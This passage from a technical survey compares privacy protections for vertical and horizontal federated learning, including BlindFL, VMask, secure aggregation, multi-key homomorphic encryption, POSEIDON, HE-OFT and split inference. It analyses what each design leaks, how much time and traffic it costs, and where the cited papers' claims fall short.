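BlindFL computes the same sums and updates as ordinary training, without replacing activation functions with polynomials. Its accuracy was therefore close to that of a model trained on the pooled features, and better than that of one trained only on the label holder's features. This held for all the datasets and models tested, including a test in which each party had half of every Fashion-MNIST clothing image.

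### What the label holder can learn from Z

Fu and colleagues prove that BlindFL is secure if one party is semi-honest. The proof treats Z as the label holder's legitimate output, so it does not cover what Z reveals. To address this, they separately prove that infinitely many values of X_A, W_A and X_A W_A are consistent with Z and its gradient.

The proof relies on the label holder having too many unknowns to solve for. Each number in Z is the sum of two numbers that the label holder doesn't know, so the 9 in the example could be 1 + 8, 2 + 7 or −100 + 109. Even if the label holder knew X_A W_A, it could not separate the features from the weights, because (X_A M⁻¹)(M W_A) gives the same product for any invertible matrix M.

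This guarantee is much weaker than that of secret sharing, which leaves every possible value equally likely. The theorem shows only that infinitely many possibilities remain, and most of them may be implausible. If A's features are all yes-or-no answers, for example, almost every choice of M turns them into fractions that could not be real records.

The label holder can also compare A's contributions for different people. Suppose a second person has the same label-holder feature, 4, but A's features are (2, 2). The label holder's contribution is again 8, A's is 4, and Z is 12. The label holder doesn't know either contribution, but it can tell that A's is 3 higher for the second person than for the first. If the two values of Z had been equal, A's contributions would have been equal too. Requirement 2 was meant to hide this kind of similarity.

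With data on enough people, the label holder can estimate the contributions. The weights stop changing after training, so it can collect Z for thousands of people and fit a linear model that predicts Z from its own features. If A's features are unrelated to the label holder's, the fitted weights will be close to W_B. Subtracting the model's predictions from Z then leaves A's contribution, apart from a constant. Infinitely many exact solutions still exist, but the label holder has a good estimate of the right one.

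Training can reveal more. If the example record makes up a whole batch, the update above changes Z from 9 to 7.95. The label holder knows its own part of the change is −0.1 × 0.5 × 4² = −0.8, so A's part is −0.25. Dividing this by −0.1 × 0.5 gives 5, the sum of the squares of A's features. If the label holder knows that A's two features are non-negative whole numbers, they can only be 1 and 2, in some order. With ordinary batches, each change in Z mixes information about many records, which makes this much harder. But a label holder that chooses the batches could run the same record twice in a row.

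The theorem also assumes that the label holder has features of its own. If it has only labels, Z is X_A W_A, and the label holder reads A's embedding directly. Adding more feature parties doesn't solve this, because the extended protocol runs the two-party layer separately with each one, and the label holder sees each party's result before adding the results up.

### Hiding Z as well

Fu and colleagues describe a variant in which neither party sees Z. Party A keeps its partial result, −19 in the example, and the label holder keeps 28. The two parties then run the top model on these shares and obtain shares of ∇Z. They convert the shares of ∇Z into ciphertexts, so that each party can compute an encrypted gradient for its own weights, and then convert the encrypted gradients back into shares. In this variant the label holder's weights also change through shared updates, whereas in the basic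 version it updates U_B with a gradient it can read.

This prevents every inference from Z described above, but the activation functions in the top model must then run on shares, which takes many rounds of messages. The proof assumes that the parties have a secure protocol for the top model, and Fu and colleagues did not time this variant. Their finding that extra layers add almost no overhead holds only when the label holder runs those layers unencrypted.

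In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026) instead split the job of combining the clients' data among several outside servers, which compute on the data with MPC. Their three protocols suit different deployments and aim to protect the outputs as well as the inputs.

### Hiding only some layers

*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shares only the layers that matter most for model completion, because sharing a whole deep network would be slow. As in ordinary vertical learning, the feature party runs the other layers itself, the label holder sees its embeddings, and the feature party sees the returned gradients.

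The first experiments tested what happens when an attacker has to start some layers of the bottom model from random values. In LeNet5, replacing the first layer reduced the accuracy of the model completion attack on handwritten digits to 55%, while replacing the fifth left it at 84%. In ResNet18, an 18-layer network, replacing the first and third layers reduced the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 28%, compared with 50% for the first and second.

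These results are compatible with the finding in *Revisiting* that bottom models mostly extract features, because good features let an attacker learn to predict labels from a few examples.

VMask chooses the layers as training proceeds:

1. The label holder trains a copy of the feature party's model, called a shadow model, on a separate dataset 1 to 5% as large as the feature party's.
2. After each pass through the data, it attacks the shadow model with model completion.
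3. If the attack is more accurate than a limit the label holder has set, it marks the layer with the largest total gradients so far for sharing and tries again.
4. Once the attack falls below the limit, the two parties share the marked layers for the next pass.

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, VMask reduced the accuracy of the model completion attack from 72.9% to 17.5%, close to the 16.9% that an attacker achieved with an untrained bottom model. The joint model's accuracy hardly changed. The protection was weaker for DistilBERT, a language model with 67 million parameters. On a question-sorting task, the attack was 28.5% accurate, compared with 19.6% for an untrained model.

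### Can the feature party recover the shared layers?

These tests assume that the attacker cannot work out the shared weights. But VMask reassembles the numbers after each shared layer, so the feature party knows both what enters the layer and what comes out. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the feature party can then solve for the weights if a batch contains at least as many records as the layer has inputs. They recommend smaller batches and argue that the attacker can't combine several batches, because the weights change after each one.

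That argument overlooks the gradients. Let Hₜ be the inputs to a fully connected layer in batch t, Cₜ the outputs, and Gₜ the gradients for those outputs. If W₀ is the weight matrix at the start of the pass, ordinary training gives

Cₜ = Hₜ (W₀ − η Σₛ Hₛᵀ Gₛ)

where the sum runs over all earlier batches. The feature party knows everything in this equation except W₀, because VMask leaves the gradients readable. It can therefore undo the changes and combine as many batches as it needs. In the experiments with flattened digit images, each party had 392 pixels and the batches contained 128 images, so four batches would supply enough equations for the first layer. The random noise that VMask adds does not prevent this, since it adds noise only between passes.

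Convolutional layers are even easier to recover, because the same small filter produces many outputs from each image. Under the paper's condition, a filter on an image 16 pixels wide, with one pixel of padding and a step of one, must be at least 10 pixels wide to be safe. VGG13, one of the networks in the experiments, uses filters 3 pixels wide. A semi-honest feature party could therefore recover the layers that VMask is supposed to hide and then run model completion as usual.

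The next table compares the designs, including the protocol that Liu, Zou and colleagues attacked.

| | Encrypted messages only | BlindFL | BlindFL with shared top model | VMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature party's bottom model | Readable to its owner | Split into shares | Split into shares | Some layers shared, but recoverable |
| Gradients for its weights | Readable to its owner as batch averages | Hidden from both | Hidden from both | Readable to its owner, or computable |
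| Gradients for its embeddings | Encrypted | Encrypted | Split into shares | Readable to both |
| What the label holder sees | Encrypted embeddings | The sum Z | Its share of Z | The feature party's embeddings |

### What partial protection saves

VMask's main advantage is speed. The table gives each method's total training time, in seconds, to reach a set accuracy in Tan and colleagues' tests.

| Network and data | No protection | VMask | BlindFL |
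|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, flattened digits | 89 | 290 | 120 million |
| LeNet5, clothing pictures | 160 | 940 | 360,000 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-100 | 380 | 7,100 | 3.6 million |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 560 | 12,000 | 3.2 million |
| DistilBERT, questions | 800 | 1,400 | 14 million |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that, for DistilBERT, VMask took 1.8 times as long as unprotected training. This was VMask's best result, and they allowed it to share layers only in the first two of the model's six blocks. For ResNet18, VMask took about 21 times as long as unprotected training.

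The times for BlindFL are harder to trust. The longest is almost four years, so it must be an estimate. It implies 2.6 million seconds per pass through 60,000 images of digits. Fu and colleagues measured 16.7 seconds per batch on 60,000 images of clothing, also split in half, or about 7,900 seconds per pass. Some of this 330-fold difference may come from wider layers, and Fu and colleagues timed only the matrix multiplications. They also wrote their own fast Paillier library for servers with 96 cores, whereas Tan and colleagues used a standard Python one. VMask is certainly faster than BlindFL on deep image networks, but probably by less than these figures suggest.

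### Adding a hardware enclave

*LP-VFedNN* (2026) adds a hardware enclave to vertical learning. An enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The parties could also hide Z by sending their partial results to an enclave, which would add them up, run the top model at close to normal speed and release only the prediction. A bottom model inside an enclave could likewise process a feature party's records while hiding the model's weights and embeddings from that party, which VMask fails to do.

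Fu and colleagues noted in their 2022 BlindFL paper that enclaves avoid most of the computationally demanding cryptography but have too little memory for large datasets. Newer hardware includes privacy extensions for Nvidia's graphics processors, but a review of *confidential computing techniques in neural network training* still lists high overheads, difficult programming and limited compatibility among the drawbacks. An enclave also requires the parties to trust the hardware, because it protects A's weights only if the manufacturer has built the chip correctly and nobody finds a way to read its memory. BlindFL's masks and ciphertexts protect the weights whatever computer the label holder uses.

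## Encrypting updates and whole models in horizontal federated learning

In horizontal federated learning, embeddings stay with the client. What needs hiding is the set of trained parameters that each client uploads, called its update, and the average that comes back. Protections differ in who can still read these values:

| Protection | Server can read | Each client can read |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every update; the average | The average |
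| Secure aggregation | The sum of the updates | The average |
| Encrypted aggregation | Nothing | The average |
| Encrypted model | Nothing | Answers to its own queries |

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets a server add up clients' updates without reading any of them. In the best-known design, by Bonawitz and colleagues at Google, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the values 5, 12 and 7 for one parameter and calculate modulo 97. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 71, and B and C on 23.

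| Hospital | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 40 + 71 | 19 |
| B | 12 | − 40 + 23 | 92 |
| C | 7 | − 71 − 23 | 10 |

The server adds 19, 92 and 10 to get 121, which is 24 modulo 97, the same as 5 + 12 + 7. It can't learn anything about A's value from the 19 alone, because the masks are random. To get the weighted average used in federated averaging, each hospital multiplies its parameters by its number of records before masking them.

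If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, C's masks no longer cancel. The clients therefore distribute the seeds of their masks beforehand with Shamir's secret sharing, so that the clients still online can reconstruct the missing seeds.

According to *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023), secure aggregation is popular because it has low overhead and does not reduce accuracy. But the clients still have white-box access to the averaged model, so they can carry out the membership inference that Nasr and colleagues tested.

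The same problem arises outside neural networks. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes how institutions can jointly look for patterns in donors' immune cells. Secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution, but donors whose data helped produce the published patterns tend to fit them better, so an attacker can use how well a donor's data fit to guess whether they were included.

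### How well a sum hides one update

Many papers assumed that a semi-honest server could learn little about one client from the sum of a single round. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this by treating the other clients' updates as noise. The server sees z = x + y, where x is the target's update and y is the sum of the others. It knows that the target sent one of two candidates, x or x′, and works out which:

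1. The server simulates the training on similar data to produce 25,000 typical updates, and calculates their mean and covariance.
2. It scales these up to the number of other clients and treats y as a Gaussian vector, which is a good approximation for a sum of many independent updates.
3. It calculates how likely z − x and z − x′ are as values of y, and picks the candidate that gives the likelier one.

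The attack's success depends on how far apart the candidates are relative to the noise:

Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′))

Here Σ is the covariance of y. When the server makes both kinds of error equally often, each error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If all updates are limited to the same size, Δ for the most distinguishable pair is at least 2√(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of other clients. This bound falls as more clients add noise, and rises with the number of parameters because the server has more values to compare.

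Ngo and colleagues ran the attack on the first training round with 60, 70 or 90 clients. On census records, with a model of only 210 parameters, both error rates could be as low as 0.5% at the same time. They were even lower on handwritten digits, with a model of 7,850 parameters. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference.

The formula suggests that n would have to be four times d to bring the lower bound on Δ down to 1, where each error rate would be about 31%. That would take 31,400 other clients for the digit model and about 45 million for an 11-million-parameter image network.

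The experiment refutes the assumption that adding up many updates is enough to hide any one of them. It may even understate the risk, since a real server sees many rounds and clients' updates are rarely independent after the first round. But its error rates don't mean that a server can identify patients with 99.5% accuracy. The server chose between two complete updates, which Ngo and colleagues had picked from thousands because they were easy to tell apart. One patient's record usually changes an update by much less than the difference between those two.

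Sums from several rounds can also expose a client directly. If a hospital's update hardly changes between rounds, subtracting a sum that excludes it from one that includes it gives a good estimate of that update. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) showed that a server can work out from the sums who took part in which round, and then recover individual updates. A malicious server can use an easier attack, presented by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, which defeats secure aggregation regardless of the number of clients.

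### Hiding the average from the server

Clients can also encrypt their updates homomorphically, so that the server can add them without being able to read the individual updates or their sum. In the simplest version, all clients have the same secret key, so any client that obtains another's ciphertext can decrypt it. Multi-key decryption avoids this by giving each client its own share of the key.

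In CKKS, the secret key s is then the sum of the clients' shares, s₁ + s₂ + s₃, and nobody computes it. Decrypting a ciphertext (c₀, c₁) means calculating c₀ + c₁·s, which the clients can do in parts. With ordinary numbers in place of polynomials, let the shares be 2, −1 and 3, so that s = 4. An encryption of 24 could be c₁ = 150 and c₀ = 24 − 150 × 4 = −576. The clients contribute 150 × 2 = 300, 150 × (−1) = −150 and 150 × 3 = 450. Adding these to −576 gives 24.

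Each client has to add a little noise to its contribution, or anyone could recover the first client's share by dividing 300 by 150. CKKS requires larger noise because published decryptions can also help an attacker recover the key.

Whoever adds up the clients' partial decryptions can read the average. If the server does this, the encryption hides no more from it than secure aggregation does. To keep the average from the server, the clients can exchange their partial decryptions privately or switch the ciphertext to a key that only the recipient has.

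If decryption needs every key share, one offline hospital can stop the training. A threshold scheme lets any t clients decrypt together, but t colluding clients can also decrypt individual updates.

### Smaller uploads with two kinds of encryption

Homomorphic ciphertexts are large, which is a particular problem for phones and sensors. Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning*, keep uploads small by combining PASTA and BFV. PASTA is a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and its ciphertexts are about the same size as the data. BFV is a homomorphic scheme for exact arithmetic on whole numbers.

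PASTA turns its key into a stream of random-looking numbers and adds them to the data. The client encrypts its update this way and sends it with a BFV encryption of the PASTA key. The server uses the encrypted key to compute the same stream under BFV, then subtracts the stream from the upload. This leaves a BFV encryption of the update, which the server can add to the other clients' encrypted updates.

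Correia and colleagues tested this with 12 clients that trained on handwritten digits for ten rounds. Accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 98.9% without encryption. Uploads were over 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone, and clients needed 30% less time, but the server's computation per client rose about 15,621-fold. The reduction in uploads is probably this large because the comparison system was inefficient, since a BFV ciphertext with all its slots filled is usually tens of times larger than its contents, not thousands.

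The design also gives all clients the same BFV secret key. Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that a client who intercepts another's upload can decrypt the PASTA key and then the update. They offer two remedies:

- **Masking:** a trusted authority gives the client and the server a common mask. The client hides its PASTA key with the mask before encrypting it, and the server removes the mask under encryption.
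- **RSA:** the client encrypts the BFV ciphertext of its PASTA key again with the server's public RSA key.

Neither design reduced accuracy, and masking took almost no extra time. But if the server colludes with a single client, it can use that client's BFV key to read every update. Both designs assume that this never happens and rely on the authority that creates the keys.

### Encrypting only some parameters

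Another way to save work is to encrypt only the most revealing parameters and send the rest in the clear. FedML-HE selects these parameters by how strongly each gradient depends on the label, another method picks the largest gradients, and MaskCrypt lets each client choose.

The main threat here is gradient inversion. An attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until this matches the gradient the client sent. Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, derived a minimum for the attacker's expected squared error E:

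E ≥ m / (D(1 − z) · S/σ² + λ)

The image has m values, the network has D parameters, and z is the fraction of those parameters that the client encrypts. S is the square of the exposed gradients' maximum sensitivity to the image, and σ² is the variance of the noise the client adds to those gradients. λ represents what the attacker knows about such images in general.

The formula depends on the number of exposed parameters, D(1 − z), rather than on the percentage encrypted. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters, so encrypting 90% still exposes 1.1 million, about 13 times as many as LeNet has in total. A client would have to encrypt 99.2% of ResNet-18 to expose as few parameters as an unencrypted LeNet. Huang and colleagues found that the guaranteed error for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3 (1.6 million parameters) stayed low up to 90% encryption. In their attacks on all three networks, encrypting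 more made the reconstructions worse.

A low minimum means only that the theory can't rule out a successful attack. The guarantee also disappears without added noise, because the right-hand side goes to zero as σ does. Huang and colleagues could add very little noise, since a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ did no harm but 10⁻³ raised ResNet-18's final loss from 1.64 to 2.55. The formula also doesn't cover membership or label inference, which may be possible even when gradients are too poor to reconstruct an image.

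### A model that nobody can read

None of these methods stops a client from inspecting the average. Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to encrypted aggregation and designed *POSEIDON*, which keeps the model encrypted even from the parties that train it. It uses CKKS with a key divided among all N parties, and protects an honest party even if the other N − 1 collude, provided they all follow the protocol.

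The parties first agree on the network's architecture and create their key shares and a common public key. One of them, the root, encrypts the starting weights. A training round then goes as follows:

1. The root sends the encrypted weights to the other parties.
2. Each party runs a batch of its own records through the network. The records are readable to their owner but the weights are not, so every embedding comes out encrypted. Polynomials replace the activation functions.
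3. The party works backward through the layers under encryption and obtains encrypted gradients.
4. The parties pass their gradients up a tree, in which each one adds its own to those it receives.
5. The root averages the total and updates the weights, still under encryption.

A pass through the neural network uses more multiplications than a ciphertext allows. Instead of using ordinary bootstrapping, the parties refresh ciphertexts together in one round of messages, with random masks hiding the contents. Sav and colleagues also perform other operations in this step, such as averaging neighbouring values in an image, with almost no overhead.

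After training, a customer encrypts a record with the common public key. Any party can run it through the encrypted model, with help from the others for the refreshes. All the parties then switch the result to the customer's key, so only the customer can read the prediction. Customers and parties therefore get at most black-box access to the model. Sav and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that use the predictions. *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) adds that the customer must have all the features, so the procedure doesn't suit vertical learning.

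The table gives the 2020 results. "Alone" means the average accuracy of parties that each trained only on their own share of the data.

| Data | Parties | Pooled, no encryption | Alone | POSEIDON | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 97.8% | 93.9% | 96.9% | 91 s |
| Epileptic seizures | 10 | 93.6% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 14 min |
| Credit card defaults | 10 | 81.4% | 79.6% | 80.2% | 9 min |
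| Handwritten digits | 10 | 92.1% | 87.8% | 89.9% | 88 min |
| House numbers | 50 | 68.4% | 35.1% | 67.8% | 61 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63.6% | 28.0% | 61.1% | 185 h |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 43.6% | 8.2% | 41.1% | 1,404 h |

Sav and colleagues extrapolated the times for 50 parties from single rounds and simulated the accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets. With ten parties, cooperation raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 3 percentage points over training alone. The gain was much larger with 50 parties, when each had too little data. Encryption lowered accuracy very little, but it limited the parties to small networks. Even without encryption, the CIFAR-10 network reached only 63.6% accuracy, compared with the 92.5% that Gupta and Raskar reported for pooled data in 2018.

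The 88-minute run on handwritten digits made fewer than two passes through the data. In a longer test with wider layers, three parties and 15 passes, POSEIDON took 73.1 hours. SecureNN and FALCON took 1.03 and 0.56 hours, making them 71 and 130 times faster, but they require data owners to divide their data into shares among three servers, two of which must be honest.

### One upload for a large pretrained model

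Training a modern language model in this way would be far too slow. Sav later co-wrote a successor, *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), that avoids encrypted training. It starts from a large public model, called the backbone, which turns a text or image into useful features. Each client trains two small additions on its own unencrypted data. An adapter adjusts the backbone's features, and a classifier head, a single linear layer, turns them into a score for each class. The client keeps the adapter and makes a single upload, the encrypted change in its head.

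Uploading only once helps protect a client because an attacker can learn more from repeated observations. Kanpak and colleagues cite a membership inference attack that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, identified 25.3% of members when it combined a client's updates from many rounds, but only 0.18% from a single snapshot.

Clients may have seen different classes, so the server averages the head separately for each class:

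new head = starting head + Σⱼ (gⱼ · Δⱼ) / Σⱼ gⱼ

Here gⱼ is client j's number of examples of the class, and Δⱼ is the change in its weights for that class. Suppose hospital A has 30 pneumonia cases and changed a weight by 0.2, hospital B has 10 and changed it by 0.6, and hospital C has none. The weight then changes by (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6)/40 = 0.3, and C has no influence on it. The server does this division under encryption too, because if the clients learned the total of 40, A and C could together subtract their own cases and learn how many B has.

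To classify a new record, a client computes its features in plaintext and encrypts them. The server applies the encrypted head and finds the highest score under encryption. The clients then switch the result to the requesting client's key. That client receives only the label because, with d features, the scores for d + 1 well-chosen inputs would be enough to solve for the head's weights. The size of the backbone does not affect the amount of encrypted computation, since the only encrypted layer comes after the last activation function.

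HE-OFT was 61 to 79% accurate on four text tasks and one image task, compared with 20 to 48% for a client training alone. It reached 85 to 96% of the accuracy of a model that the clients had combined and released openly.

The main drawback is speed, as each query took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core. Using a graphics processor to restore the ciphertexts' levels reduced this to between 56 and 255 seconds, with 13.5 MiB of traffic. The implementation also requires all clients to take part in every decryption, although the design allows a smaller quorum. HE-OFT therefore suits occasional decisions by a few hospitals or banks better than a busy online service.

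### Sharing only part of the network

*SplitML* (Trivedi, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) combines encrypted averaging with private layers for companies that want to work together to detect attacks in their computer logs. According to the method section, the clients average the layers nearest the input (the bottom model) and each keeps its own top model, so the top models can have different architectures. The abstract suggests instead that the layers nearest the input stay private.

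In each round, the clients train their whole networks on unencrypted data and encrypt the bottom model's parameters with multi-key CKKS. The server averages the encrypted parameters, and each client contributes to the decryption. The server combines these contributions, so it can read the averaged bottom model in every round. The protection for those layers is therefore no stronger than that of secure aggregation.

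After training, a client that is unsure about a log entry can ask the others. It encrypts the entry's embedding with a new key of its own, and each peer runs its private top model on the ciphertext. The embedding must be encrypted because all the clients have the same bottom model and could use it to help reconstruct the entry if the embedding were readable. The peers return encrypted labels or scores, and the client takes a majority vote of the labels or adds up the scores. Trivedi and colleagues recommend labels, which reveal less about the peers' models.

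The evidence that asking helps is weak. On 2,528 uncertain entries, adding up the scores gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the best single model. On 25,051 entries that the clients had misclassified, the majority vote was right 5.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the best single model. In a third test, the three models were right 18%, 74% and 0% of the time, and the paper reports 75% for their majority vote. That is impossible, because a correct majority needs two correct models and one was always wrong, so the vote could be right at most 18% of the time.

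Trivedi and colleagues also report a minimum "member-accuracy" for membership inference of about 37% on the shared layers and 19% on the private ones. The attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target, using data the attacker controls, and learns from them how a network responds to records it was trained on. Member-accuracy appears to be the share of real training records that the attack recognises as such. The target was a small network for handwritten digits, and the attack as described involves no encryption. The two figures therefore provide some evidence about dividing a network, but none about CKKS.

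They are also the lowest results in a table of attacks with one to ten shadow models. With the same number of shadow models, the highest results were 56% for the shared layers and 89% for the private ones. The undivided network would look safest of all if judged by its lowest result, which was 17.6%. Member-accuracy also ignores false alarms, so an attack that called every record a member would score 100%.

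The medians, which are more informative, ranged from 44 to 84% for the whole network, 45 to 52% for the shared layers and 39 to 51% for the private layers. This suggests that an attacker with only part of a network recognises fewer training records, but how much privacy the division adds cannot be determined without the false-alarm rates.

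## What encrypted inference costs in time, traffic and accuracy

Inference, which is using a trained model to make predictions, is easier to encrypt than training because there is no backward pass and the weights no longer change. But the encrypted computation must be repeated for every prediction, often while someone is waiting for the answer. It takes from a fraction of a second to almost four hours per record, depending mainly on how many layers run under encryption.

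### Ciphertext size, rotations and bootstrapping

A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials with N coefficients each, and every level of multiplicative depth makes the coefficients longer. Li, Zhang and Au (2026), in *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, give the size in bytes as

2N × ⌈(D + 1)b / 64⌉ × 8

where D is the depth, b is the number of bits per level, and the brackets mean rounding up to whole 64-bit words. With their settings (N = 32,768, D = 7 and b = 50), a ciphertext takes 3.67 MB. It holds 16,384 numbers, which would take about 66 kB unencrypted, so encryption makes the data 56 times larger. With N = 8,192 and a depth of one, a ciphertext takes only 262 kB. A deeper computation therefore starts with larger ciphertexts, which also take longer to process.

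Rotations are often the slowest part of a linear layer. Nguyen, Manh and colleagues (2026), in *PRICE*, show how much they depend on the way the numbers are packed. Suppose a server multiplies an embedding of 512 numbers by the weights for ten classes. The standard Halevi–Shoup method pads the weights to a 512 × 512 matrix and multiplies each diagonal by the embedding rotated a different distance, which takes 511 rotations. PRICE uses the empty slots instead. With 4,096 slots, it works like this:

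1. The party encrypting the embedding puts eight copies of it into one ciphertext, so the server can apply the weights of eight classes at once. Ten classes need two groups of weights.
2. The server multiplies the ciphertext by one set of weights, rotates it by one slot, multiplies it by a second set and adds the two products.
3. Each copy's 512 slots now contain 256 partial sums for each of two classes. Eight more rotations add these up, each halving the number of partial sums.

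This takes nine rotations and reduced the server's time on CIFAR-10 from 419 to 18 milliseconds. It also reduced the keys and other setup data from 402 MB to 7 MB, because the server needs a separate key for each rotation distance. Much of this improvement was already available with a method from an earlier system, PEGASUS, that needs 11 rotations and took 20 milliseconds. The new packing helps more with 1,000 classes, where it took 74 milliseconds and the PEGASUS method took 180.

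A single layer like this doesn't need bootstrapping, but a deep network does. Nguyen, Manh and colleagues cite a fully encrypted ResNet-20 that took 2,271 seconds to classify one image on a single processor thread. A more recent system, NeuJeans, ran the larger ResNet-50 in 56 seconds. Another averaged 15.76 seconds per image by processing 512 images together, but the whole batch took more than two hours and used 370 GB of memory. Batching uses the slots efficiently, but it doesn't help a customer who has only one image.

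### Rounds and bandwidth in MPC

Encoded values are much smaller in MPC, but the parties have to keep exchanging them. Fenaux and colleagues measured this overhead in vertical learning with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In their example, a customer has cards from several banks. Each bank knows some of the customer's transactions, and the banks want to detect fraud together without showing each other their records.

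The tests compared three methods, using three banks and two computing parties. The first method runs the whole neural network under MPC. In the second, each bank runs its bottom model on its own transactions, and only the top model runs under MPC. The third, a hybrid, runs most of the top model unencrypted. The tests used a local network with a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a round-trip delay of 1 millisecond, and a wide-area network with 100 megabits per second and 40 milliseconds.

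| What runs under MPC | Model size | Records | Local network | Wide-area network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Smallest | 1 | 13,880 s | Did not finish | – |
| Top model | Smallest | 64 | 0.45 s | 3.17 s | 6.4 MB |
| Top model | Largest | 64 | 15.05 s | 139.44 s | 1,732 MB |
| Small part of the top model | Smallest | 64 | 0.54 s | 3.10 s | 2.3 MB |
| Small part of the top model | Largest | 64 | 0.64 s | 3.14 s | 19 MB |

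The models had between 1 and 86 million parameters. Fenaux and colleagues ran the whole network under MPC only at the smallest size, and even then a GPU with 80 GB of memory could handle only one record at a time. At that size, moving the bottom models out of MPC made each prediction about two million times faster.

The bottom models are slow under MPC because they contain attention layers, which compare every item in a sequence with every other and apply softmax to the scores. The longest sequence had 1,534 transactions, so four layers with four sets of comparisons each produce nearly 38 million scores for one customer. Fenaux and colleagues cite measurements in which attention took up to 80% of a transformer's time under MPC, and softmax alone took 50 to 68%.

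With the largest model, sending data took 13.84 of the 15.05 seconds. Most of that data was probably masked weights. When the weights are secret, multiplying with Beaver triples requires each computing party to send a masked value for every weight. ReLU adds traffic for every activation it processes. Making the layers four times as wide means 16 times as many weights but only four times as many activations. The traffic totals for all four model sizes tested fit this pattern almost exactly if masked weights make up 1,342 MB of the largest model's traffic and activations the other 390 MB.

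The parties could avoid sending most of that 1,342 MB. The weights are the same for every batch, so the parties could send each masked weight once and keep it, as long as they mask each new embedding with a fresh random number. Sending the remaining 390 MB would take about three seconds on the local network. The hybrid would still be faster, but by much less than the reported factor of 23.5.

On the wide-area network, most of the running time for small models is spent waiting for communication rounds to finish. The smallest and second-smallest top models both needed 32 rounds, and their communication took 2.60 and 2.61 seconds respectively, although the second sent more than four times as much data. The hybrid needs 33 rounds, so it takes about three seconds at every size.

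### What the hybrid leaves readable

In the hybrid, each bank's bottom model produces a public and a private embedding. A large public head in the top model processes the public embeddings unencrypted. A small private head processes the private embeddings under MPC, and a final layer combines the two heads' outputs, also under MPC. In the largest version, each bank's public embedding has 3,072 numbers and its private embedding has 128.

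The public embeddings would normally be open to the attacks that work on any readable embedding. Fenaux and colleagues try to prevent this during training with a discriminator that guesses which bank an embedding came from. The bottom models learn to minimise

L_task − α · L_D

where L_task is the loss on fraud detection, L_D is the discriminator's loss and α sets the balance between them. This rewards the banks for producing embeddings that the discriminator can't trace. After training, it identified the right bank 31.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that the public embeddings reveal nothing about the source bank's data.

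That conclusion doesn't follow. If every bank put the customer's largest payment in the first position of its public embedding, and payments were similar across the three banks, a discriminator could not tell the banks apart, but anyone could read the payment. The experiment made this problem worse by assigning transactions to banks at random. This made the banks' data alike from the start, so the discriminator mostly tested whether their three bottom models had become alike too.

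Similar bottom models may help an attacker because, as in feature-space hijacking and SDAR, a decoder trained on one set of embeddings is more likely to work on another if the two sets are alike. A bank that can read the public embeddings could train a decoder on its own records, then try it on the other banks' embeddings.

Fenaux and colleagues report no attempt to reconstruct transactions. They also tested the discriminator only on the smallest model, which has 48 public numbers per bank, whereas the savings in time and traffic come from the largest. A better test would be to train a new decoder on the finished model's public embeddings and measure how much of each transaction it recovers.

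### Letting the client run the middle layers

Another way to reduce encrypted work is to give the client some of the layers. In Pereteanu, Alansary and Passerat-Palmbach (2022), in *Split HE*, this also has to protect the server's model, so the server keeps the first layer and between one and four of the last ones. The client receives the rest in advance. To classify an image:

1. The client encrypts the image with CKKS, and the server runs the first layer on the ciphertext.
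2. The client decrypts the result, runs the middle layers normally and encrypts the new embedding.
3. The server runs the last layers under encryption, and the client decrypts the prediction.

Pereteanu and colleagues tested how well a client could copy the missing layers if it had some of the training images. In the table, fidelity is how accurately the copy reproduces the original model.

| Last layers kept by the server | Time per image | Fidelity with 500 images | Fidelity with 5,000 images |
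|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 s | 50.8% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 4.77 s | 48.6% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 11.26 s | 43.2% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 28.56 s | 38.1% | 42.2% |

Each extra layer makes copying harder but more than doubles the time. With two layers, an image required 4.3 MB of traffic, compared with 60 MB for Delphi, an earlier system that combines homomorphic encryption with MPC. The client must also generate 641 MB of rotation keys beforehand.

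A client could mount stronger attacks than these. It knows the image it submitted and decrypts the output of the first layer, which is a convolution, so an image with a single bright pixel would reveal the filter weights almost directly. If the server keeps only a final linear layer, the client can also recover that layer by solving equations from enough predictions. It would then have the whole network instead of a copy with 59% fidelity. If the server keeps more layers, the activation functions between them prevent this simple calculation.

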